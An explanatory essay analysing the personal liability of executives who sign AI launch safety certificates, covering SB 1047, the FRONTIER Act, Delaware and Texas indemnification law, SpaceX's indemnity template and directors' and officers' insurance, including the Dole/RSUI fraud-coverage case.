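# Who pays when an executive certifies an AI launch: indemnities, insurance, clawbacks and deferred pay

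## What an AI launch certificate exposes its signer to

An AI launch certificate is a signed statement by a named executive that an AI model meets stated safety requirements for release. The requirements might come from a statute, a regulator or the company's own published safety plan. Companies already publish safety reports when they release models, but with a certificate one person, the signer, answers for its truth.

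The AI launch certificate has a precedent in financial reporting. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded securities in the United States have had to certify its periodic reports. An officer who wilfully certifies a report, knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements, faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

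The decision to launch in a large company involves many people, so if harm follows, a prosecutor or plaintiff may struggle to show that any one executive knew of the danger. A certificate establishes in advance which executive had to know. It also gives that executive a reason to ask awkward questions before signing, because ignorance becomes a weaker excuse. Officers who sign financial certificates often make their subordinates sign their own, which spreads the questioning down through the company.

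Giorgos Tsetis, who cofounded the supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, has described this second effect from experience. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argued that executives can learn what to test from a safety checklist, whereas personal exposure makes them worry about what the list leaves out. He added that such exposure brings problems to the top early and makes a leader willing to delay a product. This is one founder's recollection, from an industry whose products are much easier to test than an AI model, but it describes the mechanism clearly. It works only if the signer expects to lose something.

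### What a signer can lose

A false or careless certificate could cost its signer in seven ways. They differ in how easily somebody else can take over the cost.

| Loss | Can another party bear it? |
|---|---|
| Fines and civil penalties | Sometimes; it depends on the statute and on what the regulator or court allows |
| Damages and settlements | Usually, unless a court finds that the signer acted dishonestly or in bad faith |
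| Legal costs | Nearly always, at least while the case is running |
| Lost pay | Partly; the company can make it up with a new award unless a rule forbids this |
| Ban from office | No, though a generous severance payment softens it |
| Prison | No |
| Damage to reputation | No |

Legal fees are the first cost a signer faces, and even an executive who did everything right may need lawyers for years. This is the best argument for letting the company pay those fees, and few people would sign a certificate without that protection.

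Most civil cases settle, and a settlement usually contains no finding that the defendant was dishonest. The rules that stop a company or an insurer from paying for the signer tend to depend on such a finding. A signer who settles can therefore often have the company or insurer pay the whole sum, even where the same facts, proved at trial, would have left the signer to pay alone.

The losses a signer is most likely to face are mostly ones that other people can pay. Prison, a ban from office and damage to reputation can't be transferred to anyone else, and they are the strongest deterrents for a signer who expects to be caught. But prison normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for a false statement, proof that the signer knew it was false. That is hard to prove when the statement is about the behaviour of a system that its own makers only partly understand. A ban from office needs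 a law that provides for one. Damage to reputation is harder to assess, because a failed launch may hurt a chief executive even without a certificate. The certificate adds only the damage of having personally vouched for the model.

### Who else pays, and what is left

An indemnity is a company's promise or legal duty to pay an executive's liabilities and legal costs. It may come from the company's bylaws, a separate contract or the corporate law of the state where the company is registered, and what it covers depends on its exact terms.

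Directors' and officers' insurance, usually bought by the company, covers claims against its directors and executives. It matters most when the company has no money left or the law forbids it to pay. Policies generally withdraw cover for fraud, but usually only after a final court finding.

A clawback recovers pay that the executive has already received, so it adds to what a false certificate can cost them. In practice it may recover nothing, because somebody has to decide to pursue the money and the executive may have spent it.

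Deferral means that the company waits years before handing over pay it has awarded. If the certificate proves false in the meantime, the company can reduce or cancel the award, a step known as malus, without having to recover anything. Deferral helps only if the falsehood comes out before the delay ends.

A signer's gross exposure is everything the signer could lose under the law if the certificate proves false, before anyone else pays. Net exposure is what the signer loses after indemnity, insurance and other reimbursement. If a false certificate leads to $2 million in damages and $1 million in legal fees, and the company and its insurer pay all of it, the signer's gross exposure is $3 million and the net financial exposure is zero.

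If a legislature doubled the damages in this example, the signer's gross exposure would rise to $5 million, but their net exposure would not change. The larger bill would give the company or insurer more reason to watch the signer closely, but an ordinary corporate fine can deter the company without any certificate. The case for a personal signature depends on the signer's net exposure, and a statute's list of penalties shows only the gross figure.

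### What AI law asks of executives

Tsetis's central complaint, that nothing yet makes AI leaders personally accountable in law, is close to right about law written for AI but too broad as a claim about law in general. He notes that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, and the ordinary law of fraud does not exempt AI companies. He wants consequences for leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, who underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public, and he leaves open whether those consequences should be civil or criminal. A launch certificate would bear most directly on concealment, because a leader who kept quiet about a known problem would also have signed a false statement.

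California came closest to requiring a launch certificate. The June 2024 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to file an annual certification of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer. Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison. The state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true like one the person knows to be false, so an officer would have risked a perjury charge just by signing without checking.

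The officer's exposure was limited because much of what the officer certified was a matter of judgement. The draft asked developers for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty, that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. The certificate could therefore be true even if the model later caused great harm.

By the time the California Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, amendments had removed the perjury wording, which reduced the penalty for a false statement. The same officers still had to sign, but the document was now a "statement of compliance" for the state's attorney general. The new version was stricter in one respect, because it required a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the testing behind the statement and the contact details of any outside parties relied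 on. This made a false statement easier to detect, since it is much easier to prove whether an officer read a test report than whether a model was reasonably safe.

The amendments left the signer with little liability under the bill itself. Its main civil penalty was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and the duties it enforced fell on the developer. The bill set separate penalties for outside auditors who broke its rules, but none for the officer who signed. The statement didn't hold up a launch either, because the first one was due up to 30 days after the model's first commercial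 or public use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no executive ever signed under either version.

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are tasks for a company. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the declaration of conformity for a high-risk AI system to carry the name, function and signature of the person who signs for the provider, but the obligation behind the declaration is the provider's.

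The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model before or at the moment of deployment, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill does not require any officer of the developer to sign anything. The developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report, although the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation costs the developer up to $1 million a day. The report's content and timing suit a launch certificate, and a drafter would need to add little more than a signature line and a penalty for the person who signs.

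Under the FRONTIER Act, outsiders sign the certifications. A lead auditor certifies the results of a yearly compliance audit. For the very largest developers, a licensed verification organisation also judges whether the safeguards are adequate, and its lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The bill protects that organisation from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

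This bill itself doesn't make executives personally liable for exaggerating a model's safety on launch day, but they could still go to prison for violating an emergency order. The bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or wilfully directs a violation, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Individuals who know of the order and act together with the developer to break it can also face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A chief executive who tells engineers to keep a suspended model running is therefore personally exposed.

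The FRONTIER Act would also make it harder for a state to fill the gap. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of the bill's pre-emption clause, which would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. A state launch certificate looks very much like a disclosure about catastrophic risk. The state could argue that its duty falls on an officer, while the bill defines a developer as an entity, but it would be unwise to rely on a court accepting that.

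Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act by 1 October 2026 (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). The bill covers hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

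It is unclear whether "developers" includes the people who run them, and the two sponsors differ in emphasis. Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or face prison. Hawley, previewing the legislation in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, spoke of making corporations liable for agents they design recklessly and of letting prosecutors charge companies. The two accounts are compatible, since prosecutors can generally charge an executive who takes part in a company's crime, but they would have to prove what that executive personally knew and did. A signed certificate listing the tests the executive had reviewed would be useful evidence of both, though neither senator has described the bill as requiring one.

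Published accounts of the other federal proposals do not mention an executive certificate either. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Anthropic's draft bill puts its testing and reporting duties on developers, according to Baker Botts' November summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Individuals would be liable under that proposal, but for building the system, regardless of what anyone had certified about it.

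A certificate requirement may fit most naturally into a proposal that senators were discussing in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could ask for an executive to sign that proof. Any such legislation will probably have to wait for the new Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when the current one ends in January 2027.

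At the end of September 2026, the leaders of several of the biggest AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. The White House called the commitments "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a leader who breaks it risks embarrassment, but the accord itself imposes no legal penalty for an indemnity or an insurer to cover.

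## Reading the company's promise to pay

If a law puts a penalty on the signer, the company will usually be the first to offer to pay it. The corporate law of the company's home state lists what it may pay and the few things it must pay. A bylaw or a contract with the executive then requires the company to pay most of what the statute only permits, so anyone who reads only the statute will underestimate how well protected the signer is.

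SpaceX's *Form of Indemnification Agreement* is the company's template for indemnity contracts with its directors and officers. SpaceX filed the template in 2026 when registering its shares for public sale. The company develops AI through xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, which it has owned since February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, while Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware ones, so both states' laws matter. An indemnity is easiest to understand in the order its terms would apply to a claim.

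### Who can claim, and for which losses

The Delaware Code's *Indemnification of officers, directors, employees and agents; insurance* (2023), which lawyers call section 145, lets a company indemnify people who face a lawsuit, prosecution or investigation because of their role there. Delaware courts look for a causal link between the claim and the job. A dispute over a launch certificate would easily meet that test, because the signer signs as an officer of the company.

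SpaceX's template is for directors and officers only, but it covers almost any proceeding they could face, including legislative hearings. The protection continues after they leave and extends to work they do for another company at SpaceX's request, so a SpaceX officer who signed for xAI would have it. An xAI manager who is not a SpaceX director or officer would need a different promise. Signers at much smaller developers may have similar contracts, since NVCA's *Model Indemnification Agreement* (2020), a standard form for companies backed by venture capital, is also meant for both directors and officers.

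What a Delaware company may pay on an officer's behalf depends on who is suing. When the claimant is an outsider, such as a regulator or an injured member of the public, the Delaware Code allows the company to cover legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that the company has no power to cover a judgment when it sues the officer itself, or when shareholders sue on its behalf (a derivative suit). Any damages would go to the company, so an indemnity would hand them back to the officer. The company may still pay the officer's legal costs, but it needs a court's permission if the officer loses.

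Nearly all the liability that a signer would face under a launch certificate law falls under the generous rule, because a state's civil penalty and a lawsuit by people the model harmed are both outsiders' claims. The main exception is a derivative suit over the damage that a false certificate did to the company. Insurers sell Side A cover, which pays the executive directly, partly for such suits.

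SpaceX's template requires the company to pay judgments, fines, penalties and settlements, plus any tax the executive owes on the indemnity. Under this wording, the company would pay a civil penalty for a false safety certificate like any other penalty, as long as the signer met the standard of conduct.

The template does exclude some losses, such as repayments of bonuses and share profits that federal securities law requires. These include repayments under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which a federal appeals court has separately held that a company cannot indemnify. The exclusion applies if the executive is liable for the repayment, "including pursuant to any settlement arrangements", so an executive can't avoid it by settling. SpaceX's lawyers evidently know how to write an exclusion that covers settlements, but no such exclusion exists for safety certificates because no law has required one.

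### What the signer must have believed

Under section 145, the company can pay an outsider's claim only if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's best interests, or not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. The test does not depend on whether the certificate was true or what harm the model did.

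Delaware's courts treat an officer who knowingly causes the company to break the law as acting in bad faith, however profitable the offence. A signer who lied therefore can't defend the lie as good for the company, even if launching a month earlier could have been worth a great deal of money.

It is harder to say whether carelessness forfeits the indemnity. In a case over the Walt Disney Company's dismissal of its president, the Delaware Supreme Court held in 2006 that gross negligence alone is not bad faith, but that deliberately ignoring a known duty is. An executive who skims a test report and misses the alarming page has probably been negligent, but would be much more likely to lose the indemnity for deliberately skipping a review they know the law requires.

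An officer who loses the case may still be indemnified. Under both Section 145 and SpaceX's template, a judgment, conviction or settlement does not by itself create a presumption that the officer fell short of the standard. A conviction for a knowing lie would normally give the company all the evidence it needed to refuse payment, but a penalty under a law that punishes false certificates regardless of fault would give it very little.

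### Who decides, and who has to prove it

Someone has to decide whether a current officer met the standard. Delaware gives that decision to directors who are not parties to the case, a committee of those directors, independent lawyers or the shareholders. Directors have a conflict of interest when they approve a colleague's claim, as Open Casebook notes, so these procedures are meant to approximate a decision between strangers. They do so imperfectly, because a director with no stake in this claim may bring a claim of their own next year, and a board that approved the launch has a strong incentive to find that the certificate was honest.

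The problem would be acute at SpaceX. A law like California's SB 1047, which named the chief technology officer or someone more senior as the signer, could well require Elon Musk to sign. SpaceX's prospectus describes him as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. It projected that after the share sale he would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes and be able to elect a majority of the board. The template excludes an interested director's shares if the question goes to a shareholder vote, but directors whom Musk elected would still not be independent of him in the ordinary sense.

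The template also tilts the decision towards payment:

- As soon as the executive asks for an indemnity, SpaceX must presume that the executive is entitled to it, and the company has the burden of proving otherwise.
- If the decision-makers do nothing for 60 days, the claim succeeds automatically unless the request itself was fraudulent.
- The company has to pay within 90 days of the request unless it has decided against the claim.
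- An executive whom the company refuses can go to court or to arbitration, where the earlier refusal creates no presumption and the company must prove its case.

After an AI accident, working out why a model behaved as it did may take longer than the 60-day rule allows, and a board that waits for the answer could lose the right to refuse payment. It could refuse early, but it would then have to prove the executive's bad faith before it had all the facts. The template also forbids any amendment that reduces protection for things the executive has already done, so the board could not rewrite the contract after the accident to avoid paying.

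Even with all the facts, the company would find it awkward to prove that the signer acted in bad faith, because evidence that a senior officer knew the certificate was false would help everyone suing the company over the same launch. A board facing several such lawsuits may find it much cheaper to pay the signer.

### When the money moves

Legal bills arrive long before anyone knows whether the signer acted in good faith, so Section 145 permits advancement, the payment of legal costs as they arise. The officer only has to promise to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it, as HGV, a timeshare company, explains in its share filing. The statute lets the company decide whether to advance costs, but contracts usually require it to.

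SpaceX's template gives the company 20 days to pay once the executive submits evidence of the costs, a promise to repay and a written statement of their good-faith belief that they met the standard. Nobody assesses the executive's conduct at this stage. The promise to repay needs no security and carries no interest. The company advances costs even in a dispute over the Sarbanes-Oxley repayments that it won't ultimately cover, until someone determines that the executive is not entitled to indemnity.

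In effect, the company makes the executive an unsecured, interest-free loan. It can demand repayment only after a court has ruled against the executive and no appeal remains, and by then the executive may have little money left. If the case settles before such a ruling, the company cannot demand repayment.

The government risks violating the Constitution if it presses a company to stop paying defendants' legal fees. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 defendants, most of them former partners or employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because prosecutors had pressed the firm to stop paying their fees.

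Delaware law requires, rather than just permits, a company to reimburse an officer's legal costs to the extent that the defence succeeded "on the merits or otherwise", even if the officer did not act in good faith. Norton Waltuch was a commodities trader whose employer paid more than $35 million to settle private lawsuits over the silver market. The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Waltuch, who contributed nothing to the settlement. In 1996, a federal appeals court applying Delaware law held that this counted as success and that the employer owed him his legal costs. An executive who knowingly signed a false certificate could therefore have a legal right to reimbursement if the company paid to settle with every plaintiff.

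Waltuch had also paid $100,000 and accepted a six-month trading ban to settle a case with the futures regulator. For that case, he relied on a promise in the company's charter to indemnify him whether or not he had acted in good faith. The court held in the same judgment that Delaware law gives a company no power to make such a promise.

### Where Texas allows more

The basic test in the Texas Business Organizations Code's *Permissive Indemnification* is close to Delaware's but stricter in one respect. For official acts, the person must reasonably have believed that the conduct was in the company's best interests, not merely that it wasn't opposed to them. Texas also requires a company to reimburse a defendant only when the defence succeeds completely, but SpaceX's template covers partial success too.

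That test governs directors, and Texas is considerably looser about officers who are not directors. For them, the Texas Business Organizations Code's *Indemnification of and Advancement of Expenses to Persons Other than Governing Persons* lets a company set the terms by contract, despite the rest of the chapter. A Texas developer could therefore give a chief technology officer who has no board seat a promise without any good-faith condition, as long as no other law forbade it. SpaceX's template keeps the condition for everyone who signs.

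Texas also treats a settled derivative suit differently than Delaware does. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *General Scope of Permissive Indemnification* (2021) limits a company to paying reasonable expenses when a person is "found liable" to it. Under SpaceX's template, an executive is found liable only when a court order establishes the liability and no appeal remains. If the executive settles, there is no such order, so SpaceX appears free to pay the settlement, which a Delaware company could not do.

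The Texas Business Organizations Code gives companies the most room to cover an officer's liability. Its section *Insurance and Other Arrangements* lets a company set up insurance "or another arrangement" even where it would otherwise have no power to indemnify the officer. If the arrangement is the company's own promise, its shareholders have to approve it. Delaware gives companies similar freedom to buy insurance, but not to promise the same protection in an ordinary contract, as Waltuch's case showed.

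SpaceX has used the Texas rule. Its template states that the shareholders approved the form and that it may therefore require payments the rest of the Texas chapter would not allow. If the indemnity is unavailable for any reason, the company must, as far as the law permits, contribute a fair share of the executive's judgments, fines and penalties, based on how much each side benefited and how much each was at fault. Despite that legal limit, a statute that banned "indemnification" of signers without mentioning contribution would leave SpaceX an opening to make the payments as contribution instead.

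### Why exculpation doesn't help against a regulator

Exculpation removes a liability, so there is nothing left to indemnify. Since 2022 Delaware has allowed a company's charter to exculpate senior officers for breaches of the duty of care (in practice, carelessness). This protects them only against claims that shareholders bring directly. An officer remains liable when the company sues, or when shareholders sue on its behalf, and no charter can excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing breach of the law.

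The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Liability* chapter goes further and lets a charter limit what a "managerial official" (which includes officers) owes to the company as well as to its owners. A careless signer in Texas could therefore escape a derivative suit that would go ahead in Delaware. Like Delaware, Texas does not protect bad faith or knowing illegality.

Neither state's rule affects a regulator, a prosecutor or a person the model injured, because a charter sets terms only among a company, its managers and its owners. A drafter worried about civil penalties can therefore mostly ignore exculpation, but one relying on shareholders to punish a careless signer has to account for it.

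### What Anthropic and OpenAI have filed

Anthropic has also filed its indemnity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists indemnification among the subjects of the 14 material contracts that accompany the company's registration statement of 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law doesn't let its indemnity contract waive the requirement that the signer acted in good faith. Such a contract can greatly improve the signer's position through its procedures, so the clauses to look for are the presumption that the signer is entitled to indemnity, the deadline for a decision and the terms for advancing legal expenses.

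OpenAI began its own IPO registration with a confidential filing, CBS News reported in June 2026 in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A confidential filing keeps a company's contracts out of public view until it files openly.

Directors of a public benefit corporation also have some protection from liability. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic has told investors that its board is not liable for informed, disinterested decisions that weigh all the required interests. This protection covers a board's choice between safety and revenue, but it would not cover an officer's false statement to a regulator about test results.

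The public benefit corporation form might make a dishonest signer harder to indemnify. CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions. An officer who hid a danger to launch sooner would struggle to show a reasonable belief that this served such a company. But courts have decided very few cases on public benefit corporations, so nobody can be confident that a court would accept this argument.

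### Three signers, with and without a settlement

Suppose three executives at different Delaware companies, each with a contract like SpaceX's, sign certificates that turn out to be false. A regulator seeks a $2 million civil penalty from each executive, and each company advances the $1 million its executive spends on lawyers. One executive knew the certificate was false, another never read the evidence, and the third read all of it carefully but made an honest mistake.

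| Signer | Cost to the signer if a court makes final findings | Cost to the signer after a settlement without findings |
|---|---|---|
| Knew it was false | $3 million | Probably nothing |
| Did not read the evidence | Nothing if merely careless; $3 million if the signer deliberately ignored a known duty | Probably nothing |
| Honestly wrong | Nothing | Nothing |

Once findings are final, the indemnity works roughly as it should and distinguishes the three executives quite well. The executive who knew has to pay the penalty and repay the legal costs. The honest one pays no penalty, even if the law imposes it regardless of fault, and is entitled to have legal costs reimbursed if the defence succeeds.

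The wording of the certificate could decide whether the company can pay the penalty for an executive who signed without reading the evidence. If the executive certifies only that the model meets the requirements, they can plead carelessness. If they also certify "I have read the test results", they knew that sentence was false when they signed, which makes it harder for the company to pay the penalty. The August 2024 version of SB 1047 came close to this wording by requiring a description of what the signing officer had reviewed.

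A settlement without findings removes most of these differences. The executive who lied can now ask for an indemnity with no judgment against them. The disinterested directors are still supposed to refuse if they believe the executive acted in bad faith, but they would have to prove it themselves, against a presumption and while others were suing the company. The careless executive is even better placed, because nobody has decided how serious the carelessness was.

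The contract also makes an admission of fault less likely. Under SpaceX's template, the company may not settle a case in a way that has the executive acknowledge fault unless the executive agrees in writing. The executive needs the company's consent to any settlement it is to pay for. Both would prefer a settlement that admits nothing, so only the regulator has a reason to insist on findings.

### The Purdue executives

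A conviction doesn't require a finding of dishonesty either. In 2007 Purdue Frederick, a company affiliated with the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to marketing the drug with misleading claims about its risk of addiction. Its president Michael Friedman, chief lawyer Howard Udell and former medical director Paul Goldenheim pleaded guilty to a related misdemeanour. The offence required only that they held positions of responsibility and could have prevented or corrected the violation, and they did not admit to knowing about it.

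The three agreed to pay $34.5 million in total: $19 million from Friedman, $8 million from Udell and $7.5 million from Goldenheim. The published terms set out what each man owed, but not whether he paid with his own money or the company's. The case is therefore not evidence that executives bear penalties of this size themselves, or that companies always pay them. A test like Delaware's would not have ruled out reimbursement, because the convictions did not require proof that the men knew of the wrongdoing, so they could have acted in good faith.

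The government also barred the three men from working with federal health programmes for 12 years, which effectively shut them out of much of the drug industry. They challenged the ban, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had not properly justified its length.

### When the company has no choice

Most of the big AI developers employ executives in California, where employment law may require a company to pay even if its board doesn't want to. Section 2802 of the state's Labor Code makes employers reimburse employees for necessary losses that are a direct consequence of doing their jobs. This includes losses from obeying an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. An employee who has to sue for the money can also recover the cost of suing.

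A chief technology officer is normally an employee, so one who signed honestly has a strong claim under section 2802, while one who lied has a weak claim because it is hard to call a penalty for deliberate lying a necessary cost of the job. The claim of an executive who didn't read the evidence could go either way. A court decides these claims without the presumptions and deadlines of a contract, and the section doesn't expressly provide for advancement, so it is less convenient for an executive who already has an agreement like SpaceX's. Section 2802 matters most to a signer who has no contract or whose company refuses to pay.

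A Texas or Delaware company can't necessarily avoid California's section 2802 by relying on its home state's law. SpaceX's template applies Texas law only as far as the law of the state where the executive lives and works allows. California also voids any agreement to waive section 2802. If a developer promised never to indemnify its signer, to show that it was serious, the signer might still be able to claim the money. If California's legislature wanted signers to pay their own penalties, it would have to write an exception to section 2802 into the law that imposes them.

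## Reading the insurance policy

Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when a company's indemnity fails. Misconduct that disqualifies an executive from indemnity often doesn't rule out insurance coverage, so a signer whom the company may not lawfully pay can sometimes collect from an insurer.

Companies seldom publish these policies, but the main terms of one became public when the fruit company Dole and one of its insurers disputed them in the Delaware Supreme Court. Justice Traynor's opinion in *RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock* (2021) quotes the clauses that decided the case, and many other companies' policies have similar clauses.

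### Sides A, B and C

A directors' and officers' policy usually has three parts. Side A pays the executive directly for losses that the company does not indemnify. Side B reimburses a company that has indemnified its executives, and Side C covers claims against the company itself, as Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss* explains. Side C in Dole's policy covered only securities claims, which are mostly lawsuits by investors, so it would not have paid a regulator's fine against the company for an unsafe product.

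Only Side A directly lowers the signer's net exposure. Side B helps indirectly, because a company that expects its insurer to reimburse it has less reason to resist paying.

The three parts often share one limit, and legal costs count towards it. Dole had $15 million of cover from its main insurer, plus layers from other insurers that each paid only after the layers below had run out. Defending a single shareholder case used up the first two layers, $25 million in total. After an AI accident, the signer would compete for the same money with other executives and, if investors sued, with the company.

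A company can protect its executives from this by buying a separate policy that contains only Side A, which *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) recommended for directors. The paper also cited a 2004 survey in which 98 percent of companies had no deductible on their executives' personal cover, so a signer doesn't usually pay even the first part of a loss.

Side A pays when the company is insolvent or the claim is a derivative suit. It also helps an executive whose former company has a hostile new board that refuses to pay.

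Developers that sell shares to the public have another reason to buy insurance. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes directors and officers liable for false statements in the document that registers the shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission regards a company's indemnity for those damages as unenforceable, but Black and colleagues note that the Commission doesn't object to insurance. If a prospectus repeated a false safety certificate, the signer might have to rely on the insurer alone to cover the damages.

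### Which year's policy pays

These policies are usually claims-made, which means the policy in force when someone makes a claim applies, even if the executive's mistake is years old. If an executive signs a certificate in 2027 and a regulator sues in 2029, the 2029 policy applies, and the executive can't know its terms when signing.

An indemnity contract is safer than insurance when terms can change later. SpaceX's template protects executives against later amendments, but an insurer can add an AI exclusion at the next renewal, which would remove cover for certificates executives have already signed. Many policies let a company report a known problem early so that later claims about it fall under the current policy, but a company can't report a problem nobody has noticed.

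In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, described other gaps in coverage. Some policies don't cover conduct before a set date. After a merger, the old company's policy may exclude any claim that involves later conduct, while the new owner's policy excludes any claim that involves earlier conduct. An executive who certified a model before a merger and an update afterwards could find that neither policy pays.

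Insurers also ask AI companies for test results and other evidence of safety before they sell a policy. If the policy incorporates that evidence, an error in the evidence may give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim. A company might well attach its launch certificates to the application. A false certificate would then lead to the claim and also give the insurer a reason not to pay it.

Halbreich advises companies to negotiate terms so that only the people responsible for a misstatement lose their cover. Such terms would suit a launch certificate law, because an executive who lied might lose cover while an honest colleague stayed insured. The insurer could also prove the lie in a dispute over the policy, without waiting for a regulator to win its case. But some Side A policies rule this out by barring the insurer from cancelling cover over a false application.

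### One false certificate, four bills

Suppose hackers use a Delaware company's new model to steal money from several banks. The company goes bankrupt, and investigators discover that its chief technology officer falsely certified the model as safe. The officer faces legal costs, a shareholder lawsuit, a civil penalty and a demand to return a bonus. The company can't pay, so the officer claims under Side A of a policy like Dole's.

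| Bill | If every case settles without findings | If a court makes a final finding of deliberate fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | Insurer pays | Insurer stops paying and may be able to reclaim what it has paid |
| Shareholders' damages | Insurer pays | Officer pays |
| Civil penalty | Insurer pays if the policy covers penalties and the law allows it | Officer pays |
| Returned bonus | Officer usually pays | Officer pays |

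The columns differ because of the conduct exclusion. Dole's policy excluded illegal profits, wilful violations of law and deliberate fraud, but only "if established by a final and non-appealable adjudication" against the insured person "in the underlying action". A settlement contains no such ruling, so an insurer bound by this wording has to pay the settlement even if it is convinced that the officer lied.

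Even after a trial, the exclusion applies to a narrower range of misconduct than the good-faith test for an indemnity does. Black and colleagues note that an executive who consciously disregards a duty can lose the indemnity, whereas the usual exclusions require something closer to actual dishonesty. An officer who never opened the test reports might therefore keep the insurance. Under Dole's wording, the insurer's best reply would be that deliberately skipping a review required by statute is a wilful violation of that statute.

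Coverage for penalties is harder to predict. Many policies leave penalties out of the definition of a covered loss, or cover them only where the law permits. Dole's policy excluded anything uninsurable by law, but let the insured rely on the most favourable law among the connected states, including those where the misconduct took place, where a court imposed the payment, and where the insurer or the insured was based. Under such a clause, an executive facing one state's ban on insuring penalties could invoke the law of another connected state that has no ban. Some statutes forbid insuring particular fines, but where the law doesn't address the question, coverage depends largely on the policy's wording.

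Repaying a bonus is the expense the signer is most likely to bear personally. Insurers generally argue that returning money one wasn't entitled to isn't a loss, although some sell separate cover for clawed-back pay.

### How Delaware came to allow insurance for fraud

Section 145(g) of the Delaware Code lets a company buy insurance for its executives against any liability they incur in their jobs, "whether or not" the company could indemnify them for it. The Dole case tested how far that permission goes.

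David Murdock, Dole's chief executive, owned about 40 percent of the company and bought the rest in 2013. Shareholders sued, and after a trial a Delaware judge found that Murdock and another executive, Michael Carter, had committed fraud to push down the price. The judge held them liable for about $148 million. Murdock settled for the full amount before the judgment became final, and paid it. Other shareholders then brought a federal suit based on the same findings, which Dole settled for $74 million.

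RSUI, which had sold Dole an upper layer of cover, refused to contribute. It argued that fraud should be uninsurable and that the judge's findings triggered the conduct exclusion. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld a judgment against RSUI for its full $10 million limit plus interest.

The court reasoned that Delaware's legislature had denied indemnity to executives who act in bad faith but had let companies insure liabilities they can't indemnify, so companies could insure bad faith, including fraud. Traynor added that banning such insurance would leave many victims uncompensated, which is a fair point, since few executives could pay $74 million.

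He also relied on an earlier case in which the court said an insured wrongdoer could still suffer through higher premiums or the loss of insurance. That reasoning is much less persuasive for executives, because the company normally pays the premium.

The ruling on the exclusion matters more to a signer. A judge had already found fraud in the shareholders' first case, but the federal suit settled without such a finding, so the exclusion did not apply to that settlement. An executive who loses to a regulator at trial could likewise keep cover for a settlement with shareholders over the same certificate, if the policy has the same wording.

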